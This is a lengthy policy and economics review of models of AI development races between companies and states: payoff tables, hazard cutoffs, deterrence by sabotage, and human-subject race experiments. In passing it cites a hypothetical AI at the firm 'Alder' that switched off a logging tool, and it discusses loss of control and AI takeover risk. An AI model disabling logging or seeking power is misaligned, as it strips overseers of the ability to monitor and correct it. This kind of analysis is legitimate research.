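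The time units are arbitrary. If one unit were a year, the limit would be about ten weeks, but the example would then imply a 50% chance of disaster in a year of racing and firms that value a dollar of profit next year at five cents today. The figure therefore does not show how often inspectors should visit a laboratory.

When the hazard is greater, the firms can sustain a slowdown despite a longer delay in reacting to each other. The longest workable delay is about 0.09 units of time at a hazard of 0.6, 0.35 at 0.8 and 0.61 at 0.9. At a hazard of 1 or more, any delay is workable, because a firm that goes above the threshold alone is worse off even if its rival never reacts. But firms that start level may still race at any hazard if each expects the other to, since neither can remove the danger by slowing down alone.

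This gives companies a reason to reveal their unreleased models. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* suggests that an outside evaluator working inside the company, such as the nonprofit METR, could shorten the delay. But its model of the race treats unreleased systems as harmless. The AI that switched off a logging tool at Alder could do damage during internal deployment, while the delay kept Birch from knowing about either the system or the danger.

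### Fear that the rival will never stop

In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh examine a harder decision, in which each firm advances at full speed until it stops and can't start again. Danger comes only from building more capable systems, so it ends once both firms have stopped. If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, they don't race forever. Beyond a certain point, each knows that if it stops, its rival will too, and this makes stopping worthwhile.

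A firm may also take time to learn that its rival has stopped. In the paper's numerical example, stopping together at once is worth 10 times current profit to each firm. Racing forever is worth about 1.2 times current profit, and stopping while the rival continues forever is worth about 0.7 times. If the news takes more than 15 units of time to arrive on average, it is an equilibrium for both firms to race until disaster, even though each would get more than eight times as much if they stopped together. A firm that stopped first would lose ground and remain exposed to the danger for so long that the rival's eventual response would not make up for it. There are also equilibria in which both stop, so slow detection does not make disaster inevitable.

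Here too, greater danger makes cooperation easier. Doubling the hazard in the example raises the tolerable average delay from 15 to 35 units, because it reduces the value of racing forever more than it reduces the value of stopping first.

Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each firm may be a type that never stops, whatever its rival does. The firms can try to stop at a time they both expect, or one can stop first and hope that the other follows. Faster detection of a stop helps a firm that stops first. But it can undermine a simultaneous stop, because each firm is tempted to keep going a little longer to check that the other has stopped.

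Suppose, in the paper's example, that each firm sees only about an 8% chance that its rival is willing to stop. The firms can still stop simultaneously if detection takes more than about 2.3 units of time on average. If it takes between 0.56 and 2.3 units, every equilibrium ends in disaster. Below 0.56 units, the rival's response comes quickly enough to make stopping first worthwhile. When trust is this low, better monitoring can therefore increase the danger before it reduces it. The harmful range disappears in this example when each firm sees a chance of about 12% or more that its rival will stop.

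### How much of the hurry comes from the contest

Gan's November 2026 model, the source of the previous section's estimates for different numbers of laboratories, also separates the reasons why laboratories hurry. In the model, a laboratory slows down until another month of delay would no longer reduce the danger enough to be worth the wait. Gan calls the smallest worthwhile reduction a hurdle and measures it in points of cumulative hazard, which is the hazard rate added up over time. Twelve points correspond to about an 11% probability of catastrophe.

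In the three-laboratory example, a laboratory that delays by a month loses 0.25 points because it values later profits less and 2.5 points because it becomes less likely to win the commercial prize, for a total of 2.75. Each laboratory counts only a third of the danger it adds, so a delay must remove three times that total, or 8.25 points of danger, before the laboratory accepts it. A common rule on pace would slow all three laboratories together and leave their chances of winning unchanged, so the delay would need to remove only 0.25 points.

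With two laboratories, one that delays by a month loses the equivalent of 0.25 points because its profits come later and 2.25 points because it may lose the prize. Since each laboratory counts only half of the danger it adds, the reduction in danger needed to justify the delay falls to 5 points, which is still 20 times the reduction needed under a common rule.

Gan divides the three-laboratory hurdle into 0.25 points for discounting, 0.5 for the danger that a laboratory leaves out of its calculations and 7.5 for the contest. The uncounted danger matters more than its 0.5 points suggest, because it and the contest multiply each other's effects. The next table shows what happens in the model when one or both are removed.

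| What drives the three laboratories | Computing power for capability research | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Contest and uncounted danger | 50% | 75% |
| Contest only | 3.1% | 33% |
| Uncounted danger only | 0.33% | 12% |
| Neither (a common rule) | 0.06% | 6% |

Ending the contest first removes 63 of the 69 percentage points between racing and a common rule, or 91% of the gap. If the laboratories first start counting all the danger they add, ending the contest afterwards removes only 39% of the gap. The contest's average share across the two orders is 65%. That average falls to 44% when Gan assumes that a full-speed takeoff carries a 25% risk instead of 75%, and uncounted danger then accounts for more of the gap than the contest does.

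Gan set the strength of the contest to produce the assumed research share of 50%, so these shares do not measure how competitive the real industry is. But the calculation shows that, if the other assumptions held, impatience and uncounted danger alone would not explain such a fast race.

Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026 that provides for safety audits but does not limit speed. In the model, the accord does not slow the race because each laboratory would still gain as much from going faster. Audits could still reduce risk by improving safety work. If safety research became 25% more productive and the laboratories kept their speed, risk would fall from 75% to 63%. But the laboratories respond by raising their research share from 50% to 61%, so risk falls only to 66%. The model does not include the auditing itself,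 so it gives no evidence on whether auditors would catch a misaligned system.

### A model in which the size of the disaster makes no difference

Fudenberg and Koh find that greater danger favours restraint. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, which David Tan first posted in December 2025, reaches the opposite conclusion about the size of a disaster. In its model, two rival states each compare deploying their own AI first with letting the other deploy first.

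Suppose that deployment costs 1, that the AI has a 50% chance of working, and that a working AI gives 6 to the state that deploys it and nothing to the other. If the AI fails, each state loses 10. Deploying first is worth 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 10 − 1 = −3, and letting the rival deploy is worth −0.5 × 10 = −5, so going first is better by 2. If each state loses 100 from a failure instead, the values become −48 and −50, and the difference is still 2. The expected loss from failure is the same whichever state deploys, so it cancels out, like the shared cost in the RAND model when the rival goes fast.

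Tan's "suicide region" is the range of prizes at which a state deploys even though it expects a loss. In the example, a state prefers going first to going second once the prize exceeds 2, but it expects an overall gain only once the prize exceeds 12, so the region runs from 2 to 12. With a disaster cost of 100, the upper limit is 102. A worse disaster therefore widens the region without deterring anyone. Tan concludes that a smaller disaster that served as a warning would not stop the race either.

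Confidence in one's own safety work makes matters worse. If a state thinks that its AI has a 55% chance of working and its rival's only 50%, going first also lowers its risk of disaster. This benefit is 0.05 times the cost of the disaster, so the more the state fears disaster, the sooner it deploys. If the disaster has a cost of 20, the benefit equals the whole cost of deployment, and the state would go first even if the prize were worth nothing.

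If the prize were shared so that a working AI was worth as much to the loser as to the winner, neither state would have an incentive to go first. Tan also considers a deposit that a state forfeits if it deploys without a safety certificate. The deposit would have to be twice one state's loss from the disaster to make that state wait until deployment is worthwhile for both states together. Tan acknowledges that no company or government could pay this if the disaster were global ruin.

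### A model in which care keeps step with danger

In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025), Polborn models developers who choose how loosely to restrict their AI. A looser system competes better, but loosening the restrictions beyond some unknown point causes a catastrophe for everyone. The loosest system in use determines the risk. A developer therefore gains nothing by being stricter than its rival, and all developers choose the same level. The developer that values winning most determines how strict that level can be.

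Suppose two developers each value winning at a tenth of the loss from a catastrophe, and risk rises in proportion to looseness. The risk they take depends on how decisive a small advantage is. In the least risky equilibrium, the probability of catastrophe is 6.7% if a system that is 10% stronger wins 57% of the time, and 42% if it wins 95% of the time.

These probabilities stay the same if the technology becomes more dangerous, because the developers take enough extra care to offset the added danger. When each step of looseness carries twice the risk, both choose half the looseness. The risk does fall if a catastrophe would be worse relative to the prize. If the developers value winning at a hundredth of the loss from a catastrophe instead of a tenth, the risk falls from 42% to about 7%.

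There is always another equilibrium, in which both developers drop all restrictions. If Birch has already dropped its restrictions, Alder would lose competitive strength by keeping its own, and nobody would be safer. Polborn notes that the developers might naturally settle on the safest equilibrium, since both prefer it. But if an advantage is decisive enough, dropping all restrictions becomes the only equilibrium, no matter how little the developers value winning.

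Polborn's model also has an exception to the earlier finding that two developers are usually safer than many. When a 10% advantage wins 95% of the time between two rivals, the risk of catastrophe is 32% with five developers and 42% with two. With more rivals, loosening safety slightly is less likely to decide who wins, but a catastrophe is still almost as bad for each developer. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, including Polborn, found the opposite in their model, where firms divide a fixed pool of resources.

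### Why the models disagree about danger

Part of the disagreement comes from two meanings of greater danger. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* makes disaster more likely, while Tan makes it more severe. Only the size of the disaster cancels out in Tan's model, so its likelihood still matters. If the AI in the example had a 10% chance of working instead of 50%, the prize would have to exceed 10 instead of 2 before a state preferred to go first, because a failed AI wins nothing.

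The cancellation also depends on leaving out a third possibility, that neither state deploys. In the first example, this would be worth 0 to both. A state that trusted its rival to wait would then get 0 by waiting and −3 by deploying, so it would wait too, and a larger disaster would make waiting still more attractive. Tan leaves this possibility out on purpose, because the model describes a race already under way, in which each side assumes the other is accelerating. Tan contrasts this with the RAND model of Abraham and colleagues, in which the two sides can still choose to cooperate.

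In the models by Fudenberg and Koh, one firm's restraint can change what the other does. As detection gets slower, this influence weakens and the firms behave more like Tan's states. At a hazard of 0.7, a firm races if it is certain its rival will never slow down, which matches Tan's conclusion.

The model of a race over time and Tan's comparison differ again above the second cutoff. In the race model, the leader slows down even if its rival will not, because the follower is still below the safety threshold and creates no danger until it catches up. Slowing down therefore gains the leader a period of safety. In Tan's comparison, the rival is ready to deploy immediately with the same chance of disaster, so holding back gains nothing.

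Whether a firm slows down depends as much on what a delay achieves as on how great the danger is. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the threshold rises by itself, so time always brings safety closer. Gan varies how much safety knowledge a month of research produces. If it produces a quarter less than in the main example, the race becomes more dangerous, yet the laboratories speed up because a month of delay removes too little danger to be worthwhile. They put 95% of their computing power into capability research, and the probability of catastrophe rises to 89%. A company convinced that superhuman AI is dangerous may therefore still race if it doubts that safety research would make good use of the time.

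Tan's assumptions are most plausible for the final weeks of a secret programme, when each side believes that the other is about to deploy and that the winner will take everything. Fudenberg and Koh's fit better when companies release models every few months, watch each other closely and expect to compete for years. Two developers could move from the second situation to the first as they approached superhuman AI, especially if they stopped releasing their best models. They might then abandon years of restraint near the end, when the danger was greatest.

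### The true hazard, and whether firms believe it

In each of these models, the economist chooses the level of danger and the firms know it, so the models can't show what the real level is. In Gan's model, the 75% is illustrative and the 25% is a forecasting group's estimate of the chance that misaligned AI takes over by 2100. Gan also cites surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10%. The figures are answers to somewhat different questions, but even an average of them would not show which side of a cutoff a real race is on, because that also depends on how quickly safety work is advancing, and nobody has a scale for measuring safety and capability together.

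Each firm acts on its own estimate of the hazard. Suppose that in Fudenberg and Koh's example Alder estimates it at 0.7 and Birch at 0.3. Alder would pace if Birch did, but Birch expects to earn more by racing and can race whatever Alder chooses. Pacing therefore fails even if Alder's estimate is correct. Perfect monitoring wouldn't help, because the firms would see each other's models clearly and still disagree about how dangerous the models were.

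Near a cutoff, a small difference in the estimated hazard can change a firm's decision. A firm that puts the hazard at 0.45 would race, while one that puts it at 0.55 could accept a pacing agreement. Over one unit of time, these estimates correspond to a 36% and a 42% chance of disaster. The forecasts Gan cites differ by much more.

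## Whether winning is worth the risk: the arguments for and against racing

The models of a race take the value of winning and the danger of disaster as given, but people who advise companies and governments disagree about both. Some think a careful developer should try to win because otherwise a careless or hostile one will. Others think trying to win makes disaster more likely, even for the winner. Most of their arguments are about the United States and China, but one, the "Race to the Top", is about companies.

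### The case for racing

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 series *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that the United States had to win the race to superintelligence. He expected superintelligence to do the work of billions of scientists and engineers, and thought it could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. In the Gulf War, a coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years destroyed more than 3,000 Iraqi tanks and lost 31 of its own. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive. It might even overcome nuclear deterrence, because better sensors and swarms of tiny drones could find and disable an enemy's missiles and submarines. A dictator with such power might also keep it forever, since robotic soldiers and police would never rebel.

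On this view, holding back only helps a rival that keeps going. Aschenbrenner called hopes for a safety treaty "fanciful". Governments that took AI seriously enough to be afraid of it would also see that a delay of a few months could leave them behind permanently. Each would therefore be tempted to break the treaty before the other did.

Aschenbrenner also expected serious problems in controlling superhuman AI, and saw a long lead as the way to deal with them. The leader could use part of its lead to stop for six months at a critical moment, or to move much of its computing power to alignment research. A country two years ahead would have time for this, but one only two months ahead would have "no margin at all for safety". By that standard, Alder's two-month lead would do very little for safety. Aschenbrenner wanted the winner to impose safety rules on everyone else afterwards, much as the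 United States had offered help with peaceful nuclear technology to countries that gave up nuclear weapons.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes two further arguments for racing but rejects their conclusion. The first is that advanced AI could cure diseases and raise living standards, so delaying it would harm people. The second is that safety researchers may need advanced AI, both to study and to do some of their work, so slowing AI down could slow safety research too.

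Among companies, the main argument for staying at the front is what Amodei calls the "Race to the Top". By this he means showing that responsible practices are possible and using market forces to spread them, rather than building safe AI before others can build unsafe AI. When a recruit joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. After a few of these messages, he writes, other companies become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect, and any company can adopt the safety methods that Anthropic publishes.

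In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series*, Amodei gave the example of Anthropic's responsible scaling policy, which requires stricter security and deployment measures as models become more dangerous. He said Anthropic was the first company to publish such a policy and that the others followed within a few months. The example shows that a practice can spread quickly, though a company can copy a policy without applying it as strictly.

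Amodei acknowledges that a leading company has more influence over its rivals, but that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. The strategy has another problem if one careless developer is enough to cause a disaster. Competition can push companies to be safer without ensuring that every one of them is safe enough, which *Don't rely on a "race to the top"*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, calls the "adoption problem". Recruits and customers have the least influence over a company that doesn't need their approval, and they cannot reward precautions they never hear about.

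Amodei takes a position between the two sides. He thinks stopping AI development is infeasible and undesirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". But he wants developers to slow down enough to get through the most dangerous period safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

### How racing could defeat its own purpose

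*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts for the sake of argument that the first country with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage. It argues that the prospect of this advantage is a reason not to race, because it makes a race more dangerous.

Suppose the United States starts a national project to build superintelligence. If China can steal the research, it keeps pace and the American lead disappears. If it can't, it has a reason to attack the project's data centres before it loses the ability to defend itself. Katzke and Futerman think China would hold back from an attack if it expected a good chance of winning the race. But then the race would be close, with both countries putting almost everything into capability, and neither would have a lead that gave it time for safety work.

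The assumption also implies a greater danger from the AI itself. An AI that could defeat any army for its owner could also do so for its own ends. To gain a decisive advantage, it would have to improve too fast for rivals to catch up or intervene, and control methods might not keep pace. Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who expects AI to bring such a large military advantage should also expect a greater risk of losing control of it, though they take no position on how likely that is.

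An American victory might not protect democracy, even if the superintelligence were obedient. The few people in charge of it would have the same advantage over their own country as over foreign ones, and courts and elections might no longer restrain them. The public would have little chance to prevent this if the project were built quickly and in secret.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that racing undermines safety research. Much of this research consists of testing models for dangerous abilities or hidden aims, and a warning from such a test is useful only if the developer is able to stop. If a race doubles the pace of AI development, researchers also have half as long to study and use models at any given level before more dangerous ones replace them. This is a partial reply to the claim that safety research needs advanced AI, because researchers would get better models sooner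 but have less time with each.

Technical work on alignment would also not remove other dangers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list misuse by whoever controls the AI, preventive war, a series of disruptions that ends in collapse, and a gradual transfer of power to AI systems that each do as their users wish. Laws and international agreements might reduce these dangers, but they require time and public debate, and a race allows little of either.

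Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's central objection to racing is that it provokes the rival. When one country races, the other has reason to fear defeat and to think that mutual restraint is impossible. In 2025 they argued that no real race to AGI had begun, noting that government investment was modest, staff moved between laboratories and countries, and many advanced models were released openly. These conditions could change quickly. Their argument also depends on the rival being open to influence, since they decline to say what a country should do if it is certain that its rival will race whatever happens.

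### From a prisoner's dilemma to a game of trust

In the RAND model, making haste more harmful to both sides turned a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make a similar argument with a series of payoff tables. They start with the view they oppose, in which each country gets 3 if both hold back, 4 if it races alone, 0 if it holds back alone and 2 if both race.

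They first reduce the payoff when both race from 2 to 1, because a race is more dangerous than its supporters admit. The game remains a prisoner's dilemma, since racing alone (4) still beats mutual restraint (3). They then reduce the payoff for racing alone to 3, because the winner might not gain a decisive advantage. Finally, they raise the payoff for mutual restraint to 5 to reflect the benefits of cooperation. This makes it a coordination game, or game of trust, in which restraint is the best reply to restraint (5 against 3) and racing is still the best reply to racing (1 against 0).

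The final step depends on a judgement about how much cooperation would achieve, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum intend the numbers to represent only the order of preferences. But the tables show that fear of a mutual race isn't enough to make a country hold back. The country must also believe that it would do worse by racing alone than if both countries held back.

How much trust the countries need depends on the payoffs. If mutual restraint is worth 5, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in three chance that its rival will too. In Katzke and Futerman's example, mutual restraint is worth 10, racing alone 2, a mutual race 1 and holding back alone 0, so the chance only has to exceed one in nine. They conclude that even inspections that are far from perfect could support an agreement. That conclusion holds only if governments value mutual restraint five times as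 much as racing alone.

### A worked example with two states

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two states that each choose once between racing and pausing. The payoffs follow from stated chances of winning and of disaster. A state that "pauses" can still win, because it keeps developing superintelligence, but more slowly and with complete safety. A state that races has a safety level of 0.85, which means a 15% chance of disaster if it wins.

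A safe win is worth 1 to a state and a safe loss is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage and works like enmity in the 2013 race model. A disaster is worth −*C* to both states. Racing raises a state's effective capability by 0.15. Luck matters more when the uncertainty of the contest, σ, is larger; σ is the inverse of decisiveness in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model.

Suppose that the states are tied, σ is 0.3 and *C* is 0, so that a disaster is as bad as getting nothing. If both pause, each wins half the time. If one races while the other pauses, its chance of winning rises to

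1/(1 + exp(−0.15/0.3)) = 62%.

With a winner's advantage of 0.5, racing against a pausing rival is worth 0.62 × 0.85 + 0.38 × 0.5, or about 0.72. Pausing is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, so pausing is better. With a winner's advantage of 0.9, a safe loss is worth only 0.1, so racing is worth about 0.57 and pausing 0.55, which makes racing slightly better.

The next table shows what happens in the second case if both states come to believe that racing is more dangerous but still gain the same speed from it. Each number is a state's own average payoff.

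| Chance of disaster if a racing state wins | Both pause | It races, rival pauses | It pauses, rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| 20% | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| 25% | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.41 |

At 15%, the states face a prisoner's dilemma. At 20%, they face a game of trust, as firms do between Fudenberg and Koh's two cutoffs. At 25%, pausing is better whatever the rival does. The game changes at about 18% and 23%, so a fairly small shift in belief can turn one game into another.

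Roussel and colleagues keep the chance of disaster at 15% and vary how bad a disaster would be, which they call *C*. A *C* of 1 means that a disaster is as bad as a safe win is good. With a winner's advantage of 0.9, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a game of trust when *C* reaches about 0.18, and pausing is always better when *C* is above about 0.65. When *C* is 1, racing against a pausing rival is worth only 0.47. For governments that regard human extinction as far worse than victory is good, *C* would be much higher than 1.

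The results depend heavily on σ, however. At 0.1, a value Roussel and colleagues use in their charts, a state that races has an 82% chance of beating a tied rival that pauses. Racing is then better than pausing even with a winner's advantage of 0.5 and no extra cost of disaster (0.79 against 0.75). With a winner's advantage of 0.9, the prisoner's dilemma lasts until *C* reaches about 1.3, and a state that expects its rival to race will race too until *C* reaches about 7.9. If a small gain in speed is likely to decide the contest, only the prospect of a very bad disaster deters both states from racing.

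The model partly supports Aschenbrenner's view of a long lead. Suppose σ is 0.3 again, the winner's advantage is 0.9, and one state has a capability lead of 0.3, twice what racing adds. The leader then does better by pausing, whatever its rival does. The follower still races unless *C* is above about 0.73, because racing raises its chance of winning from 27% to 38%. If only the follower races, the chance of disaster is about 6%, compared with 15% if both race. But the leader starts with this lead in the model, so the model leaves out the danger of racing to get it.

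In the model, pausing also removes all risk, which probably makes pausing look better than it is. If careful development could still end in disaster, a state would gain less safety by giving up speed.

Roussel and colleagues think a moratorium currently has limited room to succeed, but that the perceived harm from losing control is growing. They cite warnings from leading researchers, new government safety institutes and a poll in which 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. This is indirect evidence of what governments think, as they may worry more about a rival than voters do. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump as saying, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

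### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

A country that doesn't trust its rival to stop could threaten to stop it by force. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A country that tries to gain a monopoly on superintelligence exposes its rivals to domination if it succeeds and disaster if it loses control of the AI, so they have good reason to disable the project before it is finished. A government that expects to be sabotaged in this way has little to gain by racing.

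Sabotage could begin with spying and continue with covert interference, such as corrupting training data or causing chips to fail more often. If that did not work, a rival could launch an open cyberattack on a data centre's cooling or power supply, and finally use missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that large AI projects are hard to protect because missiles can reach any data centre above ground, and building one underground could take three to five times as long as usual. They think the major powers are already vulnerable to each other in this way, whether or not their leaders recognise it.

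To maintain the standoff, Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to make clear which actions would bring which response, build data centres far from cities, and allow inspections that distinguish a bid for superintelligence from ordinary AI services. They doubt a voluntary halt would work, because each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. Katzke and Futerman, by contrast, think that states that understood the danger would need little enforcement once they could check on each other.

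*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, objects that the threat works only while projects remain visible and vulnerable. Their security would have to be strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough for rival governments to watch and disrupt the work. Better defences could upset this balance, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that a leading project could use its own AI systems to find and repair security flaws. If cyberattacks stopped working, rivals would have only missiles left, and a mistake about what was happening inside a data centre could start a nuclear war.

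There is also no obvious point at which to attack. Both sides recognise a nuclear test or a missile launch, but AI improves gradually, and a government might not know that its rival considers the next model intolerable. The threat deters only if each side understands how much the other fears losing the race or losing control of the AI. Any fixed limit would also become outdated as better algorithms and chips let smaller data centres train the same model. Deterrence could therefore delay superintelligence but probably not prevent it. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that the standoff should not last for decades, and hope that countries would use the time to agree on inspections.

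The historical record offers only partial support. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* cites Allied sabotage of Germany's atomic programme in the Second World War, US and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme, and US cyber sabotage of North Korea's. These cases show that governments will sabotage a weapons programme they fear, but not that the threat of sabotage can keep two equally strong nuclear powers at peace.

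Deterrence might reduce the danger of an AI takeover by giving researchers more time. It could also increase that danger, because each side would want AI systems trained to outwit a powerful enemy, which might encourage them to seek power. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* rates the danger of losing control as medium under a threat of sabotage and high under an American race to dominance, with a high danger of war in both cases. These ratings are judgements, but they fairly describe the trade-off between possibly gaining time for safety work and living with a constant risk of war.

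### The facts in dispute

Amodei believes that developers can make the risks of AI "very small" with the right choices. Hendrycks and colleagues write that losing control is "highly likely and the default" if people let AI improve itself at full speed, even with the best existing safeguards. Both statements can be true, since Amodei's is about careful development rather than a rush. A country deciding whether to race therefore needs to judge how careful developers would be while racing. Roussel and colleagues base their risk estimate of 15% on surveys of AI researchers, of whom between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome such as extinction. The researchers' opinions vary too widely to show whether the true risk is below 18%, where the two tied states in the model face a prisoner's dilemma, or above 23%, where both should pause.

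The size of the winner's advantage is just as uncertain. With the model's original 15% risk, σ at 0.3 and no extra cost of disaster, tied states should each pause whatever the other does if *W* is below about 0.54, and they face a prisoner's dilemma if it is above about 0.76. Aschenbrenner's argument assumes a value close to 1. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt this because AI may improve in many small steps, and a country one step behind might still defend itself even if one fifteen steps behind could not. A follower might also steal the leader's model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put AI companies at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where only the top level protects against the most capable governments. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence.

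If these doubts are right, they weaken both sides' arguments. A rival that could survive second place would have less reason to attack the leader, so Katzke and Futerman's warning about war would be less persuasive, but the main reason to race would also lose its force.

The case for racing also depends on whether the rival would stop. Katzke and Futerman describe an American government that sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build it. It considers that outcome equally bad whether or not China controls the AI. A government concerned only with its own survival would go ahead, even though it believed this put all of humanity at risk. If American restraint reduced the chance of a Chinese superintelligence from 20% to 5%, the same government would hold back.

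Influence of this kind can make restraint worthwhile even in a prisoner's dilemma. In the first row of the table, suppose the rival will certainly race if this state races, but might pause if this state pauses. Racing is worth 0.47. Pausing is worth 0.55 if the rival also pauses and 0.43 if it races, so pausing is better if the chance that the rival follows is above about 31%. To follow, the rival would have to see the pause, believe it, and still have time to respond.

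## Simulated races with people and with language models

Researchers have also observed how people and language models play simplified versions of these races. The players make real choices, but nobody builds an AI, and most of the human players risk no more than a few pounds.

### Near and distant finishing lines

The laboratory games are based on a model from *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019). In the model, a population of developers races in pairs. In each round, a safe developer advances one step and pays 1 for precautions, while an unsafe developer advances 1.5 steps and pays nothing. The two share a market worth 4 per round in proportion to their speed, and the first to reach the finishing line wins a prize of 10,000. An unsafe developer may suffer a setback that destroys everything it has earned but harms nobody else. The more often it skips precautions, the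 more likely the setback becomes.

In the one-shot models, each team works out its best choice. Han and colleagues instead use evolutionary game theory, in which developers tend to copy whichever strategies have done best so far. Some developers are always safe, some are always unsafe, and others start safe and then repeat their rival's last move.

If the finishing line is only 100 steps away, the prize is worth 100 per step and the market hardly matters. Suppose half of a developer's possible rivals are safe and half are unsafe. A safe developer shares the prize with a safe rival and loses to an unsafe one, so it wins a quarter of the prize on average. An unsafe developer beats a safe rival and shares the prize with an unsafe one, so it wins three quarters on average. It also finishes in two thirds of the time, so it earns 1.5 times as much per round from the same share of the prize. Unsafe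 development therefore earns more, and spreads, unless the risk of a setback is above 78%.

But if all developers are unsafe, each wins no more often than if all were safe. They only finish sooner, which isn't worth the danger once the risk exceeds 33%. Between 33% and 78%, they end up developing unsafely, although they would all earn more if everyone developed safely. Copying the rival's last move doesn't protect a developer, because an unsafe rival gets ahead in the first round and stays ahead.

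If the finishing line is a million steps away, the prize adds almost nothing to each round's earnings. A developer that repeats its rival's last move then loses only one round's advantage to an unsafe rival, and safe development prevails over a much wider range of risks. It can prevail even where the developers would earn more by being unsafe. For example, if inspectors catch an unsafe developer in one round out of ten, and it earns nothing in that round, the copying strategy has the advantage over constant unsafe play at risks above about 25%, although the developers would all earn more by being unsafe at risks of up to about 50%.

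A race to superhuman AI between developers a few months apart resembles the short race. In an earlier version of the same work, *Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race* (2019), Han, Pereira and colleagues suggested that advertising AGI as imminent could speed up the race and reduce precautions.

Han and colleagues judge outcomes by the developers' average earnings, so their case for taking risks doesn't count harm to anyone outside the race. Their results for the short race stay the same if the two developers share the setback. Adding more developers widens the range of risk levels at which unsafe development spreads, because a single unsafe developer can beat all the safe ones.

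### What people did in a two-company race

Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han turned this model into a game for pairs of people recruited online. They published the results in July 2026 as *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. Each player ran a company and chose Safe (one step) or Unsafe (1.5 steps) in every round, after seeing both companies' previous moves, earnings, risk and progress. Unsafe also earned more points immediately, 2.4 against a safe rival and 2 against an unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for Safe.

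From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so a race lasted nine rounds on average. The company that was ahead at the end won 100 points. If the two were level, each won 50. A winner could still suffer a setback and lose all its points. The probability of a setback was the share of the winner's moves that were Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. The losing company always kept its points.

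The table gives a player's average total, in points, if both players stick to one kind of move throughout.

| Maximum risk | Both safe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Safe against an unsafe rival | Both unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 5 | 61 |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 5 | 27 |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 5 | 7 |

At a maximum risk of 10%, being unsafe is the better choice whatever the rival does. At 60% and 90%, the better choice is to match the rival, so these two players face the game of trust from the earlier sections. Players who mix Safe and Unsafe moves have a further temptation, because a single Unsafe move is enough to beat a rival that always plays safe by half a step. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, that move carries a risk of only 10%.

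Before collecting data, Domingos and Han registered their main predictions. They expected people to choose Safe more often at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%. They also expected a player's attitude to risk, which they measured with a choice between gambles, to help predict Unsafe moves. Instead, players chose Unsafe 56% of the time at both levels of risk, and their choice of gamble did not help predict Unsafe moves.

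Players chose Unsafe 64% of the time in the 10% version, which Domingos and Han added after seeing how people behaved in the other two. The difference is statistically significant in a simple comparison, but not in regressions that adjust for nationality and other traits. Some of it may be due to who took part, since 69% of the players in the 10% version came from South Africa, compared with 23% in the 60% version.

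After their predictions failed, Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in the data. These exploratory findings need to be confirmed in a new experiment, because a long enough search will turn up some patterns by chance. The main regression covers 2,888 choices that 338 participants made from the second round on. When a player had just chosen Safe and the companies were about level, an Unsafe move by the rival multiplied the odds of an Unsafe reply by about 1.8. For a player otherwise equally likely to choose Safe or Unsafe, this raises the probability of choosing Unsafe from 50% to 65%.

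The link is weaker in the type of regression that Domingos and Han planned in advance, which gives each pair its own baseline level of Unsafe play. In that regression, the odds rise by a factor of only about 1.3, and the result is just short of statistical significance at the usual 0.05 level (p = 0.057). People do seem to have responded to a rival's Unsafe play with their own, but how strongly is uncertain.

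The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players chose Safe, each additional step a player was behind was associated with about a one-third increase in the odds of an Unsafe move. This result is only just significant (p = 0.048), and it loses significance if the regression leaves out the player's first move. After players had chosen Unsafe themselves, however, those who were ahead were, if anything, more likely than those behind to choose it again. Domingos and Han caution that these are associations and do not isolate the effect of one move on the next.

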